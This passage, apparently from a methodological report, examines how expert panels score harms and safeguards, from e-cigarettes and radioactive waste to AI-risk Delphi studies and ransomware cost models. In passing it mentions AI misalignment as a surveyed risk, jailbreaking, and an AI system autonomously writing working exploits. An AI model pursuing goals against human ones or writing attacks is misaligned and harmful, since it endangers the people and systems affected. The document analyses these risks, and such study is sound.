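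The academics who wrote the review defended the figure with chemistry. They said that the harmful substances in cigarette smoke are either absent from e-cigarette vapour or present mostly at less than 5% of the level, and often at less than 1%. This is stronger evidence than a show of hands, and it makes a large reduction in harm very likely. It still doesn't yield 95%, because harm doesn't always fall in proportion to the dose. Hackshaw and colleagues found in 2018 that people who smoke one cigarette a day have around half the extra risk of heart disease and stroke of people who smoke 20. They get a twentieth of the smoke and far more than a twentieth of the risk. (Vapour isn't dilute smoke, so its own curve may look quite different.)

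*A Comparative Health Risk Assessment of Electronic Cigarettes and Conventional Cigarettes* also supports the agency's statement. It presents its method as different, but it scored products on criteria from the same multi-criteria model. It warns that its scores for e-cigarettes are probably too low, because few people have used e-cigarettes long enough for slowly developing diseases to appear. If so, the 2013 panel had the same problem, with even less data.

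The wording still became firmer. In 2016 the Royal College of Physicians judged that the long-term hazard of vaping was unlikely to exceed 5% of the harm from smoking. By 2018 Public Health England was describing vaping as "at least 95% less harmful", which turned a central estimate into a minimum. A further government-commissioned review in 2022 called the figure broadly accurate for the short and medium term, but suggested that it might be better to move beyond a single number.

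The advice to smokers could still be right, because a smoker deciding whether to switch would make the same choice if the true reduction were 80%. But a government had the same number to work with when deciding how freely shops may sell e-cigarettes to people who don't smoke, and a true reduction of 80% might have changed its decision.

### Where to put radioactive waste

Unlike the panels that scored the harms of drugs and cigarettes, the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) scored mitigation options, and it kept a much fuller record. The British government set it up in 2003, after ministers had refused permission for an underground laboratory in Cumbria and policy had stalled. Its members included an environmental campaigner and people who had worked in the nuclear industry.

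CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) sets out how the committee compared 14 variants of storage and disposal for seven types of waste. The main choice was between keeping the waste in stores that people would guard and rebuild, and burying it deep underground. Specialists scored the options on matters of fact, and the committee set the weights, which were value judgements, after hearing from citizens' panels, schools and interest groups.

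Sixty-nine specialists took part in the first workshops in mid-2005, where they drew up a scale from 1 to 9 for each of 27 sub-criteria. Most came back for later workshops, and the scoring took place that December. Phillips's colleagues at the consultancy Catalyze ran the workshops as decision conferences. With 14 options, 27 sub-criteria and seven wastes, there were about 2,600 possible scores.

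The specialists could record a range when a single number was not enough, but the Royal Society (2006) complained that readers often couldn't tell what a range meant. Some ranges reflected uncertain science, while others reflected disagreement between specialists or covered different designs of the same option. The explanations were in a 187-page report, and most of them were missing from the short briefing papers.

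The Royal Society gave an example of how such scores can mislead. Deep disposal scored lowest for short-term safety from causes other than radiation. The score reflected only expected road accidents involving trucks carrying building materials, but a casual reader might think that burying the waste was dangerous. The Royal Society also found that workshops had made different assumptions about the same option, which agreement within each workshop did not reveal. The group working on cost assumed 41 boreholes, and the group working on jobs assumed 25 to 34.

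CoRWM had wanted environmental groups in every workshop but got fewer than it hoped, especially on safety. It admits that this may have increased consensus on the scores. To compensate, it published the scores, invited comments for five weeks, and tested the objections in the model.

### What the disagreement changed

In March 2006 the committee set its weights in public, with Phillips guiding the discussion. Deep disposal beat storage for high-level waste, mainly because the specialists thought it was safer over the first 300 years and left less work for later generations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, most options scored about the same on most criteria, so a few criteria decided the result.

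The committee then grouped the comments by sector, such as regulators, local government and environmental groups, and ran the model with scores and weights near the limits of each sector's views. The hardest test for deep disposal was the "NGO limiting case", based on the views of environmental groups.

| Criterion | Committee's weight (%) | Weight in the NGO case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
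| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity (noise, traffic, views) | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Jobs and local economy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Two scores also changed in this case. Deep disposal was assumed to burden future generations as much as storage, since a leaking repository would need cleaning up. "Phased" disposal, which keeps the repository open for a few centuries so that people can remove the waste, scored no higher for flexibility than ordinary deep disposal. Deep disposal still came first, but underground local stores were extremely close behind.

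The test was less severe than CoRWM's description suggests. Flexibility's share of the total weight fell slightly, from 16.0 to 15.6%, although CoRWM describes the test as putting much more weight on it. Its weight rose only relative to criteria whose weights fell further, such as safety and security. Flexibility was one of the main arguments for storage, and the committee calculated that storage would overtake deep disposal under the original scores if flexibility had about 35% of the weight. Under the NGO scores, where the gap had almost closed, a much smaller increase would probably have been enough. CoRWM noticed that when members discussed the options as a whole, they sometimes seemed to give flexibility far more importance than they had when weighting the criteria.

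Other parts of the ranking were easier to change. For uranium, small changes in the weights put underground central storage first. Phased disposal ranked above ordinary deep disposal for most wastes only because the specialists had scored it highly for flexibility. But most committee members thought nobody was likely to retrieve the waste once it was underground, and a low flexibility score would have dropped phased disposal below ordinary disposal.

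CoRWM didn't follow the model on this point. After long argument, it stated a unanimous preference for closing the repository early but made no formal recommendation, partly because the public had supported phased disposal. Some members thought this avoided the issue. If the committee had published only the ranking, phased disposal would have looked like the experts' choice.

The model also left out the danger a repository might pose in the far future, which is what many people fear most about buried waste. It compared the options over only 300 years, because nobody would rely on guarded stores for longer. The committee had to judge safety in the far future by discussion. In April 2006 every member endorsed the draft recommendations, which called deep disposal the best available approach and asked for secure storage in the meantime. But one member put on record a "fundamental concern" that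 the long-term safety of deep disposal had not been sufficiently demonstrated. CoRWM had defined consensus as agreement to support the recommendations, which doesn't require agreement with all of them. Most environmental groups still opposed deep disposal.

Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009), in *Nuclear risk management on stage*, call the recommendations "remarkably well-received". They had helped to run the exercise, but the description seems fair. Publishing the scores, tests and dissent probably helped. Gaining acceptance was part of the committee's job, since earlier plans had failed for lack of public trust.

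Alec Morton was more critical two years later in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks* (Dietz and Morton, 2011), which compares the committee's work with the Stern Review, a government study of climate change that used probabilities throughout. CoRWM mostly described uncertainty in words. It asked for more research on the long-term safety of disposal, but its report didn't make clear how uncertain that safety was or how much research would be enough. The government's reply was equivocal and promised no new money. Dietz and Morton think explicit probabilities would have helped settle what research was needed and under what conditions to seal a repository.

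### Showing the experts' answers side by side

In the NGO case, one group's views were kept apart from everybody else's to see whether they would change the decision. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014), who has spent decades interviewing experts about uncertain quantities, recommends something similar for individual experts. If experts disagree because they hold different theories of how something works, an average may describe a world that none of them believes in. Morgan would rather run the analysis once with each expert's answers and see whether the conclusion changes.

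For a 1995 study, Morgan and David Keith asked 16 climate scientists how much the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Fifteen gave wide and broadly similar ranges, and one gave a narrow range close to zero. Combining the answers into one curve would produce a small bump near zero, which readers might take for a slight chance that all 16 acknowledged. Showing the ranges side by side makes it clear that one scientist is nearly certain and the other 15 disagree.

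For the funder's two measures with the same average, this would show that measure A reduces the risk by at least 30% according to all six experts' figures, while measure B does so according to only three experts' figures.

Keeping the experts' answers separate has drawbacks. An official who receives six different answers can pick the one that suits a decision already made, which is harder to do when a formula is chosen in advance. Separate answers are also hard to read when there are many of them. Eight experts who score four measures on five criteria produce 160 numbers, and CoRWM's specialists would have produced many thousands. Grouping similar views, as the committee did, makes them manageable but requires someone to choose the groups.

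The funder can avoid most of the conflict by publishing the combined figure with each expert's own figures beside it. It could announce the formula for combining them before the experts answer, and note any individual figures that would change the decision. This takes little extra work if the experts have already answered separately, but it is impossible if the panel kept only its agreed scores.

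## Surveys and Delphi panels on AI safety measures

Since 2024, several groups have asked experts how to make AI safer. Most collected separate answers and combined them with a formula, so the experts didn't have to agree on a figure in a meeting. None of the groups asked quite what the funder wants to know, which is how much each of its four measures would reduce the harm from cyberattacks. Some asked which policies were promising, one asked how likely various catastrophes were, and another asked how well AI companies behave.

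### Turning a measure into something people can score

Experts need to know what they are scoring, but AI policy has no settled vocabulary. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks for reducing AI risk. They found that the frameworks used inconsistent terms and left gaps, so they proposed a taxonomy as a common frame of reference. The taxonomy is a first attempt; according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, the search began with documents the team already knew, and a systematic review should later clarify the categories.

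A category in a taxonomy helps people find measures, but it is usually too broad to score. "Outside testing", for instance, could mean that a company invites a security firm in for two days and is free to ignore the firm's findings. It could also mean that government-approved testers get a month with each new model and can block its release. Suppose four of the funder's eight experts picture the first version and estimate that testing would stop 5% of attacks, while the other four picture the second and estimate 30%. The average, 17.5%, is not an accurate estimate for either version.

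The experts may agree, though they seem as divided as the two camps over measure B were. If the funder asked about each version separately, all eight might say 5% for the first and 30% for the second.

To be scorable, a measure needs an actor, an action, a start date and a level of compliance. The question also has to name the harm, the period, and what would happen without the measure. For outside testing, the funder might write:

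*From January 2028, the five largest AI developers give outside testers 30 days with each new model and fix every serious weakness before release. Of every 100 cyberattacks that would succeed with these models' help if the developers did only their own testing, how many would this stop in the first year?*

An expert's estimate of how much a measure helps depends on the baseline, which is easy to forget. Developers already test their models, so outside testing adds less to current practice than it would to no testing at all. An expert who compares outside testing with no testing will give a higher figure than one who compares it with current practice, even if they agree about everything else.

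The drawback of a precise question is that the score applies only to the version it describes. If the developers agree to 10 days instead of 30, the funder has to adjust the estimate or ask again.

### When most experts call a measure effective

In 2024 Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 specialists in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, and chemical and biological weapons. The specialists judged 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale risk from general-purpose AI. The survey had only one round, so nobody revised an answer after seeing what others thought. The specialists considered a wide range of the measures both effective and technically feasible. The three highest-rated measures were sharing incident reports and security information, outside audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of respondents rated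 each of these effective in every risk area.

These percentages show how many people think a measure works, which is different from how well they think it works. Here are two invented measures, each judged by 100 experts:

| | Measure C | Measure D |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who expect no effect | 10 | 55 |
| Experts who expect some effect | 90 | 45 |
| Reduction in risk that the second group expects | 2% | 60% |
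| Share who would call the measure effective | 90% | 45% |
| Average expected reduction | 1.8% | 27% |

Twice as many experts would call C effective, but on average the experts expect D to reduce the risk 15 times as much. A funder that chose by percentage agreement would fund C. Passing the 60% mark in all four risk areas doesn't solve this problem, because a measure can have a small effect in every area.

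All three of the winning measures also produce information. An incident report or an audit doesn't stop an attack unless somebody acts on it. Respondents who called audits effective may have assumed that a company would fix the problems auditors found, or that a regulator would force it to, while those who disagreed may have assumed that nothing would happen. A yes-or-no answer about effectiveness can't separate these assumptions from views about audits themselves.

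The figures are also less precise than they look. If all 76 specialists rated a measure, 60% is about 46 people, and a similar sample could easily have given 50% or 70%.

Such a crude question is useful because it saves experts time. Twenty-seven measures and four risk areas make 108 combinations. Experts can give careful ranges for about 20 quantities a day, so covering them all would take each expert more than five days. A quick survey can reduce the list to the few measures that deserve that effort, provided the organisers also keep measures like D, which a large minority expects to work very well.

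### A panel that became more sceptical

RAND, where the Delphi method began, has since used it on AI policy. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures in three online rounds in January and February 2025. They assessed whether each category could give people incentives that make an AI catastrophe less likely, and considered most categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility.

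The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The panel thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. RAND's summary gives this order without ratings or a measure of spread, so it doesn't show whether the experts agreed about mandatory audits.

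Outside audits were rated among the best measures in the 2024 survey, while mandatory audits were rated among the worst in RAND's Delphi. These results are compatible, because audits can be effective even if politicians are unlikely to require them. The survey asked about effectiveness and technical feasibility, whereas RAND's panel also judged whether American politicians would pass a law requiring audits and whether they should.

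Asking experts for a single estimate that combines a measure's effect with its chance of adoption loses information that a funder could use. Suppose mandatory audits would cut a risk by 30% and have a 10% chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by 5% and have a 60% chance of adoption. The expected reduction is 3% in both cases, so a combined estimate would not distinguish them. But if the funder could raise either chance by ten percentage points, working on audits would add six times as much to the expected reduction as working on standards.

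By the end of the Delphi, the panel had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. This may be because experts read one another's reasons and found the pessimists convincing. It is just as plausible that panellists moved towards the majority without learning anything, as the laboratory experiments showed can happen, or that they gave different answers when asked again, as people often do even without feedback.

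The news may also have changed the experts' minds. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety the same day. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Experts therefore had good reason to think federal rules less feasible in February than in early January, regardless of what the rest of the panel said.

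A panel can become more sceptical when members drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. If eight of 24 experts rate a measure's feasibility at 4 out of 5 and the other 16 rate it at 2, the average is about 2.7. If the eight optimists then drop out, the average falls to 2.

Organisers can rule out some of these explanations by comparing rounds using only the people who answered both, asking anyone who changes a rating to explain why in writing, and having a few panellists answer again without feedback. If those panellists become just as pessimistic, the feedback probably didn't cause the shift. With 24 experts, such a group would be tiny, so the written reasons would probably be more useful.

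Researchers can partly check the panel's revised judgments against which measures become law, but the horizon is five to ten years.

### Catastrophe with and without "pragmatic mitigations"

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, by MIT and the University of Queensland, of AI risks rather than safety measures. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to consider 24 risks, from discrimination to dangerous AI capabilities. Most of the experts' ratings covered only the risks they said they knew about. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

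For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause in the next five years. "Catastrophic", the highest level, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks.

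The answers were anonymous. In later rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings, as well as other people's comments, at least some of which came with an AI-written summary. The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Stable answers are therefore weaker evidence of settled opinions than if the experts had started from a blank form.

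The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity, and for AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval for that average | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
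| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | not given | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5 and 10% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). It stayed above 5% for all 24.

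The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks can't be attributed to any particular safeguard, so it is of limited use to a funder who wants to know how much safeguards reduce a risk. The researchers kept the scenario vague on purpose because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor people on numbers that meant little to them. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. One may have thought of filters and another of an international treaty.

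On average, respondents rated each of the 24 risks as less severe with mitigations, and every difference was statistically significant. This is weak evidence of how well mitigations work, because the same people rated both scenarios and hardly anyone would say that sensible, cost-effective efforts make things worse. The significant differences show only that most people gave lower ratings with mitigations, as expected.

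Saeri and colleagues add that risks with a high starting probability had more room to fall. Percentage reductions partly correct for this. The probability fell by 44% for dangerous capabilities, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% for concentration of power. These three figures are close, so the experts may have applied a similar discount to each without working out what mitigation would do in each case. The probability for competition fell by 58%, which may mean that the panel considered it easier to influence.

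Readers also can't add the risks together, because the categories overlap. The panel's answers therefore don't imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, as 18 separate and unrelated catastrophes with a 10% chance each would. For example, an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A safeguard that prevented this would lower both probabilities, and a funder that added the two reductions would count the benefit twice.

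In their study, Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations work or how hard each risk is to reduce. They list this as a limitation and suggest a separate Delphi on the effectiveness and tractability of individual measures. That study would be more useful to the funder than this one, as long as it defined its measures more precisely than "pragmatic mitigations".

### Where the MIT panel still disagreed

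The experts mostly agreed that typical harms would be "substantial", the middle level, but they differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with little history to learn from, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, than about risks such as cybercrime.

The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the panel's average, so a reader could easily miss how much the experts disagreed. The intervals would shrink if more people took part, even if those people disagreed just as much. Individual answers must be spread far more widely. If all 120 panellists who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated that risk, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points around the average of 21.5%. Since no answer can be below zero, many experts must have given figures well below the average and a few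 far above it. A panel in which four-fifths said 10% and the rest said 70% would have a similar average and spread.

The online dashboard from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, also shows averages across all experts. But the group has published the data, so anyone can plot the individual answers.

Some of the disagreement was about wording and remained after three rounds. One panellist, after reading other people's comments, asked whether to judge the harm from AI in absolute terms or against what would happen without AI. The feedback revealed this ambiguity, but the panellists still had to answer the same question. The scale also caused problems. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. The levels also treat very different harms as equal, and the researchers suspect that permanent authoritarian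 rule is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The panel also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. It named AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible. Saeri and colleagues think the remaining disagreement about vulnerability is mostly factual, so better evidence might settle it, while the disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. For example, people with different views of blame can disagree about whether a company that rents out computers should be held responsible for what its customers' AI systems do, and a fourth round would not have resolved that disagreement.

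How much consensus the panel reached on these questions depends on which of the paper's two definitions is used. Both require at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median. The main text also requires more than 60% of the panel to have chosen the median itself, while the supplement requires more than 50%.

### Collecting ideas separately and ranking them together

MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* draws on private interviews with 48 experts from organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and RAND. Interviewers asked them what they would do over the next two years to prepare for transformative AI if money and talent were unlimited. The experts produced 208 proposals in eight areas, from technical research to crisis preparedness. Senior participants at a retreat held by Halcyon Futures then challenged the proposals and prioritised them.

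Private interviews kept the first speaker from anchoring the list, and MxSchons was struck by the breadth of the results. But the people at the retreat could influence one another, and readers can't tell from a list of their priorities whether a proposal ranked highly because everybody liked it or because one respected person argued for it.

Respondents also had to ignore cost and the supply of qualified people, which a funder can't do. A project that needs 500 scarce specialists may be a poor choice for a funder even if it is an excellent answer to a question that assumes unlimited talent. MxSchons shared the report with grant-makers, including the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving, as a planning resource. Before using it, they would need to add what each project costs and how many people could do the work.

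*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is even more collective. It came out of an international meeting in May 2026 and presents a "global understanding" of which research problems matter most. A text like this can help governments coordinate and show them that a topic has wide support. But it is a poor substitute for scores, because people can endorse a list without agreeing on the order of its items or how much any of them would achieve. It also ranks problems for research, and a problem can deserve more research because no available measure solves it.

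Neither exercise is consensus scoring as FMEA teams practise it, because a list of priorities need not give each item an agreed score. The funder could collect proposals in private interviews, as in the first half of the Peregrine method, and then turn the best ones into precise questions for an IDEA panel.

### Seven graders and one average

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven academics and campaigners review the evidence and give each company a grade from A to F in each area, with written reasons. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is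 4), and Mistral came last with an F.

This is a form of independent elicitation with mathematical aggregation, but the published result shows as little of the reviewers' disagreement as a consensus score would. A company that gets a C from all seven reviewers averages 2.0, and so does one that gets three As, one C and three Fs. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each area without naming the reviewers.

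Reviewers also choose their own weights for the indicators, so two of them can accept the same facts and still give different grades. Some indicators openly depend on values. The information-sharing area covers whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company that is very open about its models could still lose credit for disagreeing with that statement.

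Changes in grades between editions also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions. The summer edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use of AI, so a company's grade could fall even if its behavior had not changed.

The grades don't measure how well any safeguard works. A B for a company's safety framework means that the reviewers consider it fairly good, but nobody has estimated how many attacks it prevents. The reviewers' written reasons may help the funder more than the grades do. For instance, the reviewers complain that some frameworks lack measurable thresholds and clear authority to act on them, which suggests that a scorable question about frameworks should specify both.

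### Who is on the panel

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteered for the MIT panel may be more concerned about AI than other experts. The team could track responses for two of its four ways of recruiting, direct invitations and nominations by colleagues. Of the 826 people it invited in these ways, 163 (20%) took part. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or signed up on a public form.

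They also point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They compared their results with those of a forecasting platform and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since 20% and 2% are an order of magnitude apart, and a funder might act immediately at 20% but wait at 2%. The study had no seed questions, so readers cannot tell which panellists were well calibrated.

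Letting people rate only the risks they know about brings in more knowledge, but it also gives each risk a different panel, made up of people who chose to work on that risk and may think it unusually serious. Only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. The makeup of the panels may partly explain why environmental harm tied with weapons and cyberattacks at 12%.

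One question went to all 272 experts, who could name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th in severity when specialists in that risk rated it. This shows that a ranking can depend on who answers and what they are asked. It doesn't prove that the specialists were biased, because the two questions differ.

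The exercises handled conflicts of interest differently. The index's reviewers don't work for the companies they grade, though two of them founded campaigning organisations. Peregrine interviewed people at the leading companies, who know what is technically possible but might benefit if a funder backed their proposals. In the MIT study, nine panellists worked for leading AI companies and 156 worked at universities and other research organisations.

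The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT study and reviewed its design, and two bank employees are among the study's many authors. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank did not influence the data, analysis or reporting. The conflict of interest seems mild, since a bank has little to gain from a particular estimate of AI misalignment. The researchers also argue that anonymous answers limit the effect of panellists' own interests, although anonymity can also make it easier for panellists to act on them.

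The funder could deal with this more directly by asking its experts to declare their interests and then calculating each result with and without those who have a stake in the measure. If the filters rank first only when the people who built them vote, the funder should know that before it pays. The builders can still explain to the other experts how the filters work.

Later studies would also be more informative if each invited different people. Eight participants in the 2024 survey are also named in the MIT study, as is Elie Alhajjar, who co-wrote the RAND report. Agreement between such panels comes partly from the same people giving their views more than once.

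Panel scores also go out of date. The MIT experts gave their last answers in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50. The panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and its 12% with mitigations both predate these findings. The funder should record the date of every score and ask its experts again when the models change.

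## Estimating how much AI safeguards reduce risk

None of these panels on AI policy estimated how much one defined safeguard would lower the risk of one defined harm. To do that, an expert has to estimate the probability or cost of the harm with the safeguard and without it. The difference is the safeguard's effect. Both figures are estimates of fact, unlike a rating of 7 for "effectiveness".

Hardly anyone can estimate such figures in a single step. Suppose the funder asks how much damage ransomware gangs (criminals who lock up a company's files and demand money) will do next year with the help of AI models. The answer depends on how many gangs there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and what each success costs the victim. Risk modellers ask experts about each of these separately and combine the answers by computer.

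### One risk, four factors

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI and other organisations published a general method of this kind, along with a set of models that use it. The method is the one for which Murray and colleagues adopted the IDEA protocol. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

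expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They then multiply the chances of getting through each step, given that the attacker got through the one before.

Murray and colleagues start with a baseline in which attackers get little or no help from AI, and take its figures from incident reports, case studies and industry statistics. A specialist then reviews each model. To test whether this review works, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. Few teams run a check like this, but this one involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than honest ones.

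Experts then estimate how AI changes each factor. Since that depends on how capable the AI model is, the questions refer to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a gang is to get through a step if its AI model can solve a certain task but nothing harder. The expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values between them. The analysts can then use a new model's benchmark score to update the risk estimate without another panel, at least until models can solve every task.

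### A filter that changes one factor

The cyberattack models assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities, so they don't estimate the effect of any safeguard on it. But the same arithmetic can do so. The figures below are invented:

| | No filter | Filter | Filter, and gangs attack more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 10 | 15 |
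| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of having a program that works | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of locking the files before anyone notices | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks per year | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly damage | $40 million | $24 million | $36 million |

In the second column, the filter cuts gangs' chance of having a working program by 40% and changes nothing else. Because the factors multiply, the damage also falls by 40%, whether there are 20 gangs or 2,000. The funder can work out this percentage with good estimates of just the step the filter changes, but it needs good estimates of every factor to compare the $16 million saved with the cost of the filter.

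In the third column, the gangs make up for their lower success rate by attacking more often, so the filter saves only $4 million. They might instead give up, which would make the filter more valuable. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. The funder should therefore ask about every factor that a safeguard might change, not only the one its designers targeted.

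A model can also leave out a way round the safeguard. Suppose gangs can either write a program with AI help, with a 50% chance of success, or buy one, with a 40% chance. If the two are independent and gangs try both, the chance that at least one works is

0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

With the filter, the first chance falls to 30% and the total to 58%, so the filter reduces the damage by 17% instead of 40%. Adding more detail would catch more of these routes, but Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate very small steps may each picture a different attack, so that the combined figures describe an attack that couldn't happen.

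### Keeping each expert's answers together

The experts don't have to agree. After they give their second private estimates, the analysts fit a probability curve to each answer. A computer then picks an expert at random, with every expert equally likely to be chosen. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' beliefs about the total damage.

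Drawing all the factors from the same expert matters because averaging each factor across experts can produce a total that none of them believes. Suppose one expert thinks there are 100 skilled gangs that each attack once a year and succeed 10% of the time, and another thinks there are 1,000 clumsy ones that succeed 1% of the time. Both expect ten successful attacks a year. If the analyst averages each factor first, the result is 550 gangs that succeed 5.5% of the time, or about 30 successful attacks a year, three times what either expert expects. FMEA teams run into the same problem when they average ratings before multiplying them.

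The curves matter too, because best guesses tend to be too low for quantities with a long upper tail. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the researchers use a curve whose mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

If the curve runs from 100 to 900 gangs and the most likely number is 200, the mean is 300. An analyst who used only the most likely number would understate the expected damage by a third.

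Murray and colleagues found that their panel of nine experts on ransomware disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities have no upper limit, while probabilities can't exceed 100%. Disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. A few very large values pulled the average of the simulated totals above the middle half of the results, so the figure for expected damage depends heavily on the experts who gave the highest estimates. A funder should see each expert's total as well as the pooled one.

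Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same answer for all five tasks. Nobody would have noticed either problem if the panel had recorded only one agreed number.

### Fifty estimates for one model

The ransomware model has ten factors and five tasks for each, so every expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate used IDEA's four-part format and included a written reason, and the experts went through two rounds. One round takes two and a half days at the usual pace of about 20 questions a day, but the experts worked on it part-time over weeks or months. The researchers approached 43 specialists to find nine who would take part. They skipped factors whose baseline probability was already at least 85%, since AI could hardly raise those further.

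That covered one type of attack, without any safeguards. To add the funder's four measures, the experts would have to re-estimate every factor that each measure might change. The funder could save effort by fixing a single level of AI capability, which would reduce the 50 estimates to ten. It could also save effort by first running the model with rough figures to see which factors affect the ranking of the measures.

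Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Their models are more useful for showing where experts disagree and which steps deserve a safeguard.

### Forecasting an epidemic with and without safeguards

A panel can also skip the factors and estimate the final probability directly. The largest such study on AI safeguards is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It reports forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI models could do and which safeguards were in place.

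| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI models match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI models give half of non-experts a certain dangerous laboratory ability | 1.25% |
| The same ability, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

With the safeguards, the forecast falls by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, which reverses about nine-tenths of the rise from 0.3% to 1.25%. The superforecasters also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. These questions are much closer to what the funder needs than "pragmatic mitigations" were, because they specify the harm, the year and the measures.

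However, the 0.4% forecast is for a package that includes measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), a requirement that the most advanced models stay proprietary, and the screening law. A funder that can pay for only one of these can't tell from the forecast how much that one would achieve alone. Screening would also stop some people who never used AI, so safeguards could push the risk below 0.3%.

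The 68% may not be any expert's opinion either. Suppose three experts gave these forecasts:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | none |
| Expert 2 | 1.25% | 1.0% | 20% |
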